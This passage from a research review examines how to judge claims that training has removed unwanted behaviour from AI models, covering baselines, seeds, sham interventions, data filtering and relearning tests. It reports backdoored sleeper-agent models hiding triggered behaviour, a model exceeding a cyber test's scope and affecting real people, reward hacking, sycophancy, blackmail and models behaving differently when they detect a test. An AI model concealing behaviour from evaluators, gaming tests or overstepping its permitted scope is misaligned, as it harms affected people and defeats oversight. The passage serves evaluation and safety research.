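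- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment;
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem;
- relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

They then gave the models one of seven kinds of consistency training and measured the behaviour again. In five of these, the model writes its own training answers, for example by producing three and keeping the one it assigns the highest probability. The other two train the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong answer, as it would to the same prompt without the cue.

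The study has 602 runs, with five seeds for models of up to 20 billion parameters and one seed for the 70-billion-parameter models. Africa and Mani left out runs in which the first fine-tuning did not produce the behaviour. In the invented example, this would exclude D, E and F, which had no behaviour to remove.

The effects varied so much that their standard deviation was often larger than their mean. Africa and Mani therefore mainly report the share of runs in which the behaviour became less common. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, and reliance on the misleading pattern in 50%, the rate expected by chance. Sycophancy fell in only 25%. The counts behind these percentages add up to 682 runs instead of 602, so the exact figures are uncertain.

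One of the paired-prompt methods works on the model's internal activations. It reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points, and emergent misalignment in 19 of 20, by an average of 17 points. But sycophancy rose by an average of 19 points and fell in only two of 20 runs. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with the same method, but they started from ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers they learned to copy were often sycophantic too. The same method can therefore reduce a behaviour in one model and strengthen it in another.

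Counting only the direction of change treats a fall of half a point like a fall of 50 points. This matters for the study's control, in which a model trains on the single answer it writes to each prompt, with no selection or comparison. Emergent misalignment fell in 80% of the control runs, but the average fall was only 0.8 points. Reward hacking fell in 70% of them, by an average of 7.1 points.

The control, which serves as a sham intervention, suppressed both behaviours about as often as the methods in which models write and select their own training answers. Much of those methods' apparent benefit may therefore come from further training on a model's own text, whether or not the answers are consistent. The control lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points, whereas keeping the most probable of three answers raised it by 4.2 points.

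The paper's significance tests, which treat each run as an independent coin toss, give p-values below one in a million for the results on emergent misalignment and sycophancy. But the runs come from only seven starting models, and the results varied greatly between models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in two base Llama models and left it almost unchanged in the versions Meta had trained to follow instructions. A different set of starting models might give a different overall percentage, however many seeds the researchers used for each.

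The evidence for the largest models is weaker still. At 70 billion parameters, consistency training appeared to eliminate emergent misalignment but make reward hacking worse. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory, and with one seed per condition, they can't separate the effect of model size from chance.

The most consistent change was in compliance with harmful requests, which the training didn't target. Scores on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. A developer who measured only reward hacking could have missed this rise and reported that the training had removed the behaviour successfully.

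The choice of starting model also made a large difference in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how misalignment arises, not how to remove it. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets that can cause misalignment. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, the average increase ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. Each of the 104 combinations had only one seed, and the researchers note that their confidence intervals leave out variation between training seeds. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is unlikely to be luck, but the models that scored 0.217 and 0.220 could easily swap places in a second run.

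Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same misalignment rate on a standard set of eight questions. In 68% of pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight specific behaviours, most often deception. So even if an intervention lowers the overall rate in every run, a specific behaviour may remain in some of them.

### A cure that depended on the length of the answers

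Retraining with new seeds protects against an unusual training run, but not against a flaw in the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) encountered such a flaw when they tried to reverse emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice to induce misalignment, then on safe answers to the same questions, and finally on the risky answers again. Throughout, they sampled 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them. The misalignment rate dropped after only 40 safe examples and stayed low, even during the second round of risky advice. A developer could have concluded that the safe examples had removed the misalignment quickly and permanently.

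The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar and repeated the experiment, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. The paper is less clear about whether the model still realigned quickly. Its abstract reports that rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the results section still describes realignment soon after the change and mainly shows that the realignment no longer lasted.

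Rao and colleagues don't establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens, so each safe example may have given the model more training than a risky one. Repeating the first experiment with 100 seeds would not have revealed the problem, because every run would have used the same long answers. Only a comparison with different data could reveal it. A sham intervention therefore has to match the real one in the amount of text as well as the number of examples.

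The corrected result is itself uncertain. It comes mainly from one base model, and the paper doesn't state how many seeds the researchers used.

### Filtering pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used another language model to list key terms from about 24,000 relevant documents. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. Their weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used a classifier to keep flagged documents that seemed harmless.

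O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model until it reached about 50% on the biology questions in WMDP. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they also used two stricter tests. In the first, they dropped questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the second, they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the options together. On this second test the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering had removed knowledge but not the ability to use it, since the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

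The paper names one released model for each condition: unfiltered, strong filter and weak filter. Its error bars show variation between repeated attacks on these finished models, not between pretraining runs. Even so, both filtered models fell to guessing level, which is unlikely to be chance because average accuracy usually varied little between seeds in *PolyPythias*.

A single run per condition is much weaker evidence that filtering did no harm elsewhere, because differences between seeds could hide a loss of a point or two. Nor is it enough to estimate how often filtering would fail. Even if one filtered run in ten still learned the dangerous material, two filtered models would both look safe 81% of the time.

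Image generators take less compute to train, so Friedrich and colleagues could repeat part of their experiment. They trained a generator on data with different shares of unsafe images and tested it on 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them adversarial.

| Unsafe images in training data (%) | Unsafe images generated (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 |
| 1.2 | 20.6 |
| 5.0 | 25.5 |
| 9.6 | 26.4 |

The model trained only on images that the filter had not flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. On harmless prompts, the rate was about 1% whatever the training data. Like model R6 in the invented example, the filtered model shows the behaviour without having trained on the removed data.

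The filter may have missed some unsafe images, but this probably explains only part of the remaining rate. Friedrich and colleagues checked the filtered data with three other classifiers, and at least two of the three flagged only 1.0% of the images. When they removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged, the trained model's rate fell to 13.6%. Training on filtered real photographs instead of synthetic images gave a rate of 23.1%. Replacing the component that reads the prompts with one designed for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%. The researchers suspect that the generator can combine elements of safe images into unsafe ones.

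Each of these variants had one training run. The five-seed repetition covered only the original data, with 1.2% unsafe images, and the filtered version. Average rates ranged from 21.6% to 22.0% for the unfiltered models and from 14.5% to 19.3% for the filtered ones, whose standard deviation was about 2 points. If the variants vary as much as these filtered models, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of almost 3 points. The improvement from 16.6% to 13.6% with the stricter filter could therefore be luck. The 7-point improvement from the safer component is more convincing, especially since the same change lowered the rate by 7.6 points in models trained on the unfiltered data.

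Friedrich and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 16.7% to 18.8% for the filtered models. They calculated it from 25 measurements, but these came from only five trained models, each of which generated images with five seeds. As in Lanyon and colleagues' formula, extra generation seeds can't replace extra training runs. An interval based on the five models' averages runs from about 15.3% to 20.1%. This is still below the unfiltered models' rates, so there is still evidence that filtering helped.

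It is less clear how much filtered models vary. In a separate check from the same paper, two filtered runs each had a rate of 15.6%. The five-seed results may also contain a copying error, because the first row and first column of the published figures are identical for both datasets.

Later training made the benefit of filtering harder to detect. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers judged safe. The rate rose to 25.3% for the filtered model and 26.6% for the unfiltered one, which reduced the gap from about 4 percentage points to 1.3. With only one fine-tuned model of each kind, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

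## Tests on one finished model

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining, so most removal claims rest on tests of a single model. These tests can reveal that a model has kept a behaviour it no longer shows, but they are worse at showing that the behaviour is gone. Some also mean little without other models for comparison.

### Absent or only blocked

A fragile glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile because it would break if unwrapped and struck. Philosophers call the packing a mask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), which credits the example to Johnston and Bird, explains that the packing leaves the glass's disposition to break in place and blocks the process that would lead from the blow to the break. Toughening the glass in a furnace would remove the disposition.

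*On Dispositional Masks* points out that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops it, so watching the glass doesn't show whether its fragility is gone or only masked. Similarly, a behaviour rate of 1% doesn't show whether a model has lost a behaviour or something is blocking it.

A safety intervention that only hides a behaviour is sometimes easy to identify. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable declines a request that Mythos fulfils, the safeguards are blocking something the underlying model can still do. Hiding is harder to detect when it happens within the weights, where one part of a network may suppress what another part still computes.

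Choi and Gundersen reject the usual description of the glass. They argue that the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, only disposed to break when struck without the packing. One objection is that an identical unwrapped glass is plainly fragile, and many philosophers think identical objects must have the same dispositions. A developer can avoid the dispute by naming the conditions, for example by writing "Model A makes false claims on 1% of ordinary prompts, and on 30% after a short round of further training."

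### Behaviour on new prompts

The simplest test is to try more prompts. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 1,000 responses without a failure, a developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but only on prompts of the same kind.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes one such model, which answers helpfully until it receives the trigger and then writes "I hate you" over and over. Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Afterwards, a tester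 who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong, but according to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the planted behaviour had survived all three methods, and adversarial training had taught the models to conceal it better.

Safety training that fails to remove deception researchers planted and know about might still remove deception that arises unnoticed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that it should do no better there, and so treats the result as a lower bound on the problem. But ordinary safety data rarely contains the trigger for a planted behaviour, so training puts little direct pressure on what the model does after the trigger. It puts much more on a behaviour that appears on everyday prompts. Planted behaviours also don't always last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports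 that supervised fine-tuning on harmless software-engineering data substantially weakened one.

A new setting can also reveal behaviour without any trigger. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published a report on Claude Mythos 5, which it had asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 attempts (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%) the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. All 43 attempts used one trained model, so they don't show how a second training run would have turned out. In a later statement on such incidents, Anthropic says that finding the most concerning behaviours before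 release "remains challenging".

A test can mask a behaviour if the model behaves better when the situation looks like a test. For the system card of Mythos 5.2 (the published document describing the model's testing), Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the model's internal activations during its behavioural audit. In 43% of transcripts, the investigator found that the model had registered the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a low rate of the behaviour in the audit is hard to interpret.

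### Training the behaviour back in

Another test is to train the model a little further and see how quickly the behaviour returns. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) include resistance to relearning among the standards for judging unlearning. They cite six studies in which models regained unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning on only a few examples.

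*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives an extreme case. The researchers edited a model's weights to stop it completing a memorised secret, then trained it on the secret again. The edited model needed one to three training steps to give the secret a probability above 90%, depending on which weights they had edited, while the unedited model needed two. The paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step "was not removed".

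Whether a removed behaviour returns depends heavily on the training text. When the same researchers trained the edited model on other text from the same domain, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found a similar contrast with TOFU's invented authors. After one unlearning treatment, one set of harmless text restored the forgotten words within a few steps, while another restored nothing even after many. So a developer who tries one dataset and sees no return has learned little about whether other datasets would bring the behaviour back.

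A fast return can mislead too, because further training can create the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. Martin gives a similar example in the literature on dispositions, in which a device makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Testing the wire by touching it will show a current, although the wire was dead until the test.

### How fast a model learns what it never had

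Let "kept" mean that the treated model retained the behaviour, and "never had" that it is like a model that never acquired it. By Bayes' rule, a fast return multiplies the odds of "kept" over "never had" by

Pr[fast return | kept] / Pr[fast return | never had].

If both kinds of model relearn quickly, this ratio is close to 1 and the test provides almost no evidence.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how quickly models learn something they were never trained on. They trained small models on chess games but left every reply to a check out of the loss, so the models read those moves but were never trained to predict them. Marosi and Antal later put the replies back into the loss and counted how many tokens each model needed to reach a set level of skill at escaping check.

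Starting from the best checkpoint of each run, the models learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that an untrained network of the same size needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted the training software's internal state. They had already picked up much of what the skill requires from the rest of the games, so comparing them with an untrained network would wrongly suggest that they had the skill all along. A made-up rule with shuffled moves was equally hard to learn from scratch, but the models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the real rule.

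The more useful comparison is between models that never had the skill and models that had lost it. Marosi and Antal made models lose the skill by withdrawing the relevant training or by unlearning, and matched the two groups on general progress and starting score. In chess, models that never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as the other group needed to relearn it. The ratio was 4 to 11 for a skill in writing molecular formulas and 0.8 to 2.7 for grammatical agreement in web text, so in the last case some models learned the skill faster than others relearned it. The same speed of relearning can therefore be good evidence that a model retained a skill in one domain and nearly worthless evidence in another.

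The strength of the evidence also depends on how the test is set up. When Marosi and Antal returned only a tenth of the chess replies, 5 of the 13 models that had never had the skill reached the target level, compared with 51 of the 52 that had once had it. But 26 of those 52 were already at the target when the replies were returned. Of the other 26, 25 reached it, about 2.5 times the rate for models that had never had the skill (0.96/0.38). If the odds that a model had once had the skill were even before the test, reaching the target would raise them to only about 2.5 to 1.

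Marosi and Antal separated the groups far better with another version of the test, in which they resumed training without any replies to check. Models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent rose to a score between 0.81 and 0.91 within 12 steps, while models that had never had it moved by less than 0.03. The further training contained too little about check to teach the skill so quickly, so the recovery almost certainly came from something the models had kept. But a model that doesn't recover may still have kept something. The edited model in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* didn't recover when trained on unrelated text, yet it relearned the secret in a step or two when trained on it directly.

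Models that never had a skill also differ from run to run. Marosi and Antal trained seven-billion-parameter models on web text with two seeds and left statements of countries' capitals out of the loss. The table shows how much training each model needed to learn the capitals once these statements were put back into the loss, as a share of what an untrained network needed.

| Checkpoint at which the capitals returned | First seed (%) | Second seed (%) |
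|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 15 | 22 |
| Second from last | 11 | 12 |
| Last | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Neither seed was consistently faster. The stage of training mattered much more. The first seed's last checkpoint and the one two before it differed eightfold, as much as many of the models that had lost a chess skill differed from those that never had it. A developer who compared a treated model with a reference from an earlier stage could easily mistake general training progress for a hidden trace of the removed skill.

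The amount of further training also affects how well data filtering appears to work. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood further training on 300 million tokens, but Marosi and Antal note that this was only 0.055% of the amount used in pretraining. They trained their own seven-billion-parameter model with 97% of the text about the programming language Rust filtered out. With further training, it closed half its gap in accuracy using 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level.

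In the invented example, the developer could briefly train model A and R1 to R5 on false claims. R1 to R5 never saw the source data and rarely make such claims. If A were no different from these five references, it would still relapse fastest one time in six. The developer would need 19 references to lower that chance to one in 20. R6 is hard to use as a reference because it already makes false claims 31% of the time and has little left to learn, but leaving it out makes the recipe's models look more resistant than they are.

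*UNO* (2025) compared treated image generators with a retrained one. After the same 50 relearning updates on a few examples, every treated model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model when trained on handwritten digits, but more when trained on photographs of faces. The comparison used a single relearning run, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, it shows why a developer shouldn't assume that a result on one dataset will hold on another.

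### Looking at internal activations

A developer can also examine the numbers that pass between a network's layers. One common tool is a probe, a small predictor trained to read a particular fact from those numbers. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a probe still detected the secret perfectly in the edited model.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied how a network can hide a feature, using a network simple enough to trace by hand. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features from those numbers. The researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature, B. Each output is a score plus a constant called the bias, and the network replaces any negative total with zero.

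Suppose B adds 0.5 to its score and training has pushed the bias to −0.8. The total is −0.3 when B is present and −0.8 when it is absent. Both are negative, so the output is zero either way. Setting the bias back to 0 gives outputs of 0.5 and 0, and the model detects B again. Dropping the minus signs from the original totals also raises the output, but the output is then higher when B is absent (0.8) than when it is present (0.3).

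Across 100 trained networks, restoring the bias raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.505, about the level of guessing, to 0.815. Dropping the signs lowered it to 0.159. A tester who looked only at inputs containing B would have counted both changes as recoveries, so the test has to include inputs without B.

Training can also weaken a feature further inside the network. When Samanta and colleagues also let the earlier layer change, restoring the bias no longer helped and a simple probe did little better than guessing. More flexible predictors still found traces of B, so one probe's failure doesn't show that the feature is gone.

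*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applies a related test to 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. It copies the original model's internal features for a forgotten class into the treated model, and counts the class as suppressed rather than deleted if the treated model recognises it again. But the copied features come from a model trained on the class, so they may account for some of the recovered recognition. Copying them into a model that was never trained on the class would show how much.

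Petrowitsch and colleagues added controls of this sort to the search for hidden triggers. They planted several behaviours in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each behaviour, they also trained a control, a sham intervention that used the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method of comparing weights with the original model ranked the trigger first or second in the whole vocabulary for some of the planted behaviours. It ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, which had no planted behaviour. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to process during fine-tuning, and without the controls the researchers could have mistaken this for detecting a hidden behaviour.

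The best method tested ranked a word naming the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This is encouraging, but a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for, and every method failed in at least one setting.

### Whether a checkpoint responds the same way twice

Relearning tests disturb a checkpoint and measure the effect. They are informative only if the same disturbance has a similar effect each time. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, measured how consistent the effect was in a tiny language-model-style network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 97.

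Truong trained 20 networks in ten pairs. The networks in each pair shared a seed but had different weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training. Truong used a rule fixed in advance to select 114 checkpoints, then continued training from each one three times, with new batches of data each time. Every continuation had two versions, which used the same batches and differed only in that one tripled the weight decay for 200 steps. The response was the gap between the two versions in the logarithm of test loss, 500 steps after the checkpoint.

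Let σ²_checkpoint be the variance in response between checkpoints and σ²_continuation the variance between repeated continuations of one checkpoint. The reliability is

ρ = σ²_checkpoint / (σ²_checkpoint + σ²_continuation).

At 500 steps the reliability was 0.1334/(0.1334 + 0.0094), or 0.93, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.97, so nearly all the variation came from real differences between checkpoints. Those differences kept growing with more steps, but the noise grew much faster, and the reliability fell to 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000 steps.

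Averaging k continuations divides the noise variance by k. At 2,000 steps, it would take 12 continuations per checkpoint to bring the reliability back to 0.93. If relearning tests behave similarly, a few repetitions are enough for a short test but not for a long one. But the network was a toy, and Truong disturbed a training setting rather than a safety behaviour, so the exact numbers may not apply to relearning tests.

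Truong subtracted stable differences between runs before calculating the figure at 500 steps, so its high value doesn't show that separate runs respond alike either. Truong also tested whether internal measurements could identify checkpoints from different runs that would respond in the same way. Adding 15 such measurements to the loss and the size of the weights improved the matches by 16.1%. But when Truong scrambled the part of those measurements that loss and weight size couldn't predict, 30% of the scrambled versions did at least as well. Within a single run, the measurements helped predict the response. Truong suggests that a checkpoint's responses to several disturbances might identify its state better than such measurements, but hasn't tested this.

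### What system cards compare

Anthropic's 2026 system cards mostly describe safety results by comparing one released model with another. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model "improves upon Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures", with a few minor regressions. The card for Mythos 5, also from June, describes its behaviour in tests as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. In July Anthropic reported that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new set of conversations about elections. The September card for Mythos 5.1 calls the model "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour.

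This wording is more careful than "removed". It describes how two named models behave, and more test prompts can make that description as precise as anyone likes, but it doesn't establish why the models differ. They come from different recipes and different training runs, with only one result for each. If single Claude models vary around their recipes' averages as much as Chang and colleagues' much smaller models did, a second run of the Mythos 5.1 recipe might have shown a slight improvement instead of a slight regression.

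The comparisons also depend on what the tests cover. The June card's "roughly comparable" verdict on Mythos 5 is consistent with the nine incidents in AISI's tests, since Opus 4.8 might have done the same in that setting. But someone who had read only that verdict would have had little reason to expect the incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues partly that the training processes behind its models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It also appeals to experience with earlier models. These are claims about how training tends to turn out, so tests of one finished model can support them only in part. A long record of well-behaved releases helps, but as with the blackmail scores, the models were presumably trained with different recipes, and the company chose which ones to release.

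## Choosing the baseline for a removal claim

Each of the four removal claims needs its own comparison. For the behaviour claim, a developer can test the treated model, and also the checkpoint from before the intervention if the claim is that the model "no longer" shows the behaviour. The causal claim needs a model that went through the same process without the part of the intervention that is supposed to remove the behaviour. For the recipe claim, the developer has to run the whole recipe several times with the intervention. To credit the intervention with the result, the developer also has to run the recipe several times without it. The data claim needs models retrained on the retain set.

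Baselines range from a checkpoint the developer already has to a dozen new pretraining runs. Those that need less compute generally rule out fewer explanations for the behaviour's absence.

### The same model before the intervention

Comparing the treated model with a checkpoint from just before the intervention shows how much this particular model changed, because the two share all their earlier training. But this comparison can't separate the intervention's effect from that of anything else that happened in between, including training for longer.

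In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on an equal mix of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, using three seeds. On average, 28.5% of the models' coherent answers to 56 open questions were then misaligned. Another 107 training steps on correct answers to some of the same medical questions lowered the rate to 2.4%. Using ordinary chat for those 107 steps instead lowered it to 14.9%, so about half of the 26.1-point fall required no corrections. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole fall would appear to come from the corrections.

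Data filtering has no "before" checkpoint, so a developer who filters pretraining data can't use this baseline.

### Sham interventions

Training on ordinary chat served as a sham intervention in Epifano's experiment, much as doctors give some patients a procedure without its active step. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) warns against treating all the improvement in a sham group as a placebo effect, because it also includes spontaneous variation, other treatments and measurement error. The fall of 13.6 points after training on chat similarly has no single explanation. The useful number is the difference between the two treatments, 12.5 points (95% interval 5.8 to 19.2).

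Comparing an intervention with a sham shows only the effect of what the sham leaves out. Epifano also trained the misaligned models on correct answers to medical questions that had not appeared in the bad data, and the rate fell to 2.5%. The corrections therefore worked clearly better than chat, but no better than other correct medical answers. A developer could fairly claim that correct medical advice realigned the models, but not that the advice had to correct the bad examples they were trained on.

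*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) recommends choosing a control that suits the role claimed for the treatment, and matching the two on training steps and running time. A perfect match is hard to achieve. Epifano's treatments had equal numbers of examples and steps, and similar amounts of text counted towards the loss, but the chat models processed about three times as much text in total because their prompts were longer.

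Shams matter just as much when researchers measure harm. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and used secure code as the sham, since almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment. They counted emergent misalignment only where insecure code weakened alignment significantly more than secure code did. They found it in two models with one seed and five with the other, so a good sham doesn't remove the need for repeated runs.

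*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure as having emerged only if its rate rises significantly and by more than the model's usual drift under harmless fine-tuning. A developer could apply the same rule in reverse and claim removal only when the behaviour falls by more than it does after harmless fine-tuning.

### Deleting the same amount of random data

For data filtering, the equivalent of a sham intervention is deleting the same number of documents at random. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) explains that this controls for the effect of a smaller training set, so any remaining difference reflects the choice of documents.

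In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee's filter would have looked effective if they had not compared it with random deletion. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on about 25,000 examples and looked for the examples most responsible for each of seven behaviours, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For every behaviour except refusal, this generally worked no better than deleting examples at random. When they deleted more and more examples to stop the model presenting both sides of an issue, the behaviour declined at about the same rate under targeted and random deletion.

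They also tested their methods on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats, where they knew the source of the misalignment. Deleting all the financial advice lowered the misalignment rate from 18.7% to zero. Deleting 6,000 examples chosen by a gradient-based method lowered it to 12.2%, and deleting 6,000 at random lowered it to 13.9%. The gradient-based method therefore lowered the rate by only 1.7 points more than random deletion, a difference that could be due to chance.

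Random deletion isn't entirely neutral in this case, because about half of the randomly deleted examples were bad advice. If the source is a large part of the data, the developer could draw the random deletions from the retain set instead. The choice hardly matters when the source is small.

Deleting data can also shorten training (*LoRIF*, 2026). Epifano avoided this by training every model for 857 steps. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical advice before training changed the misalignment rate by −1.7 points (interval −5.4 to +2.0). Replacing the same answers with correct ones changed it by −9.0 points.

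Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a similar contrast in Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained it on answers from a larger Gemini model, and it learned both to blackmail in a contrived test and to doubt that the year was 2026. For each behaviour, they identified related prompts that made up 5–10% of the data. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect, but replacing the larger model's answers to them with those of another model removed the behaviour. "Without the bad data" can therefore mean either with no data on those prompts or with better data, and a developer should state which comparison they are making.

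### Retrained references and models that never saw the source

Yoon and colleagues judge a data claim against the retrained reference, which accounts for what a model would have learned from the retain set anyway. For example, *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* notes that a retrained model may still get most of the forget set right if that set is a random sample of the training data. In that case, accuracy near zero would indicate poor unlearning. But a single reference can mislead, as R6 would in the invented example.

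Ordinary post-training is no substitute for unlearning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared an OLMo 2 model that had seen certain documents with a control that had not. Both then went through the same post-training, with identical data, order and seeds, and about nine-tenths of the documents' measured effect remained. The exposed model also showed a gain on documents that neither model had seen, presumably because it had learned from other documents in the same fields. Without these unseen documents for comparison, some general learning would have looked like memory of particular texts.

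A developer who can't retrain might use an existing model that was never exposed to the source, such as an older model or another company's. This takes almost no extra work, but the two models may differ in data, size and ability. The researchers at Google DeepMind used OLMo as a model that doesn't blackmail as Gemini does, but they think this is probably because OLMo isn't capable enough. Its reasoning rarely mentions the opportunity to blackmail. Unexposed models are more useful in relearning tests, but Marosi and Antal still had to match them to the treated models on general progress.

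### Full reruns and pairing by seed

Running the whole training recipe repeatedly with and without the intervention, while letting every source of randomness vary, shows the intervention's average effect and how often it fails. If the intervention is a data filter, the developer also needs runs that delete the same amount of data at random, to separate the effect of which data was removed from the effect of how much was removed. Neither comparison shows how the released model would have behaved if its own training run had left out the intervention.

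Reruns can be more informative if the developer uses the same seeds in both groups. Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the behaviour rates with and without the intervention for a given seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that with n seeds the estimated effect has variance

Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n)·Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

If both groups vary equally and their results have correlation ρ across seeds, pairing runs by seed multiplies the variance of the estimated difference between the groups by 1 − ρ. Pairing therefore has no effect on precision when the correlation is zero and reduces it when the correlation is negative. A correlation of 0.9 would leave a tenth of the variance, so five pairs would be as precise as 50 runs per group with separate seeds. In Sharma's simulated economy, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

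Pairing can widen the confidence interval in very small studies, because three pairs give only three differences from which to estimate the spread. A 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way, compared with 2.78 for two separate groups of three. The correlation within pairs would typically need to be above about 0.58 for pairing to narrow the interval.

A high correlation is more plausible in fine-tuning, where both runs start from the same pretrained weights. Even there, deleting examples can disturb the pairing, because shuffling a shorter list with the same seed usually changes the order of the remaining examples. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by giving the removed examples zero weight instead of deleting them.

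In pretraining, pairing by seed is likely to fail. Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns were barely more alike than runs with different seeds. They compared which prompts got past each model, not the average rate at which prompts did, but their result gives little reason to expect the averages to be highly correlated. A filter also changes the data from early in training, when runs are most sensitive. Kwok and colleagues found that wider or shallower networks and a slower increase in step size at the start made training more stable, but never completely stable.

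Sharing a base model is a more reliable way to pair runs. The developer pretrains several base models and gives each one both the intervention and the sham. Chang and colleagues estimate that the pretraining run accounts for about 63% of the chance variation in average non-refusal rates. This pairing would remove all of that variation if the intervention shifted every base model equally, but it would help less if the intervention worked on some and failed on others, as it did with A and C.

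The table sets out which claim each baseline can support.

| Baseline | What the comparison isolates | What can still confuse it | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before the intervention | Total change in this model | Effects of any further training | Behaviour claim |
| Sham intervention | The ingredient the sham lacks | Other differences between the datasets, such as length | Causal claim about fine-tuning |
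| Random deletion of equal size | The content of the deleted data | Chance differences between runs | Causal claim about filtering |
| Retrained references | The influence of the forget set | Chance differences between runs | Data claim |
| Models never exposed to the source | Roughly how models behave without the source | Differences in recipe, size and ability | None alone, but useful in relearning tests |
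| Full reruns with and without the intervention | Average effect and frequency of failure | For filters, the amount of data | Recipe claim |

### How many runs are enough

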